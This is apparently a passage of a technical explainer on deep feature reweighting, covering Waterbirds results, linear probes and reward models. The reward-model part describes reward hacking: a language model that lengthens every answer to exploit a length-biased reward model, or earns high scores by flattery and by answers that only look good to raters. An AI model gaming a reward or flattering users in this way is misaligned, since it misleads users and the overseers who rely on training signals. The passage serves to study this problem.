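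The spurious link can also change after deployment, and this can change which method has the higher average accuracy. Le and colleagues report accuracies for each Waterbirds group. If 23% of the birds are waterbirds, as in the training set, these give average accuracies of 98.9% for ordinary training and 95.4% for DFR on photographs with the usual background, and 83.4% and 91.6% on photographs with an unusual one. Ordinary training therefore has the higher average as long as more than about 71% of photographs have the usual background. If an engineer expects the link to hold as strongly as in training, reducing the model's reliance on it will lower average accuracy somewhat, which is worthwhile only if errors on the minority groups matter enough to justify the loss.

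If the setting changes in a way the reweighting set didn't cover, the engineer has to refit the layer on new examples. This can work even if no one has identified what changed. Ye and colleagues trained networks on images in three styles, such as photographs and sketches, then refitted the last layer on labelled images in a fourth. Accuracy averaged 91.7% across the four choices of new style, or 94.1% with their frozen features. But if the new data has its own spurious link, the refitted layer will learn it, so someone has to check the groups again.

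### Is there a last layer to refit?

DFR applies most clearly to linear probes, because a probe is itself a last layer. A probe is a linear classifier that an engineer fits on a language model's internal activity, for example to detect whether a text is about a nurse. In the biography experiment by Marks and colleagues, a probe trained on balanced data hardly relied on gender.

The engineer can also move a probe to another layer if the decoding test gives a poor result. But refitting a probe changes only what the probe detects. If the language model relies on gender when it writes, it will continue to do so.

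**Reward models.** A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, $r(x,a)=w\cdot e(x,a)$, for an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$. People compare pairs of answers, and training fits the probability that they prefer $a$ to $b$:

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot[e(x,a)-e(x,b)]}}$$

This is logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features, so an engineer can freeze $e$ and refit $w$ on balanced pairs. If the reward model favours long answers, the balanced set would contain equal numbers of pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and pairs in which they preferred the longer one. A program can sort the pairs by counting words. If people prefer the longer answer 70% of the time, 1,000 pairs contain about 300 counterexamples, so finding enough of them is easy.

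Length can be measured without human labels, but it is harder to decide whether it is spurious, since a longer answer may be better because it is more complete. Other features, such as flattery, need human labels. In some cases no counterexamples exist, as when raters see only tasks they can easily check. No comparison can then train the reward model to score a good answer above one that merely looks good to a rater.

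Any remaining reliance on a spurious feature is also more harmful in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier. A classifier that still gives length a little weight will make a few extra mistakes, but a language model trained against a reward model with the same flaw can raise its score by making all its answers longer, so training will tend to lengthen them. A good worst-group score on existing answers is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is safe to train against.

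A language model that writes text has a final linear layer that scores every possible next word or word fragment. But a habit such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief involves many different words, so the engineer has no single set of classes to balance. Changing the layer would also affect everything else the model writes. If the task is only to choose between fixed answers, the engineer can instead fit a classifier on the model's internal activity, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with BERT on MultiNLI.

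For open-ended text, engineers usually have to change weights throughout the model. The projection method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues does this during training. Another option is to fine-tune the model on examples that break spurious links. When Yang and colleagues did this with a model that answers questions about images, its general performance fell by far more than mean accuracy did with DFR on the standard benchmarks.
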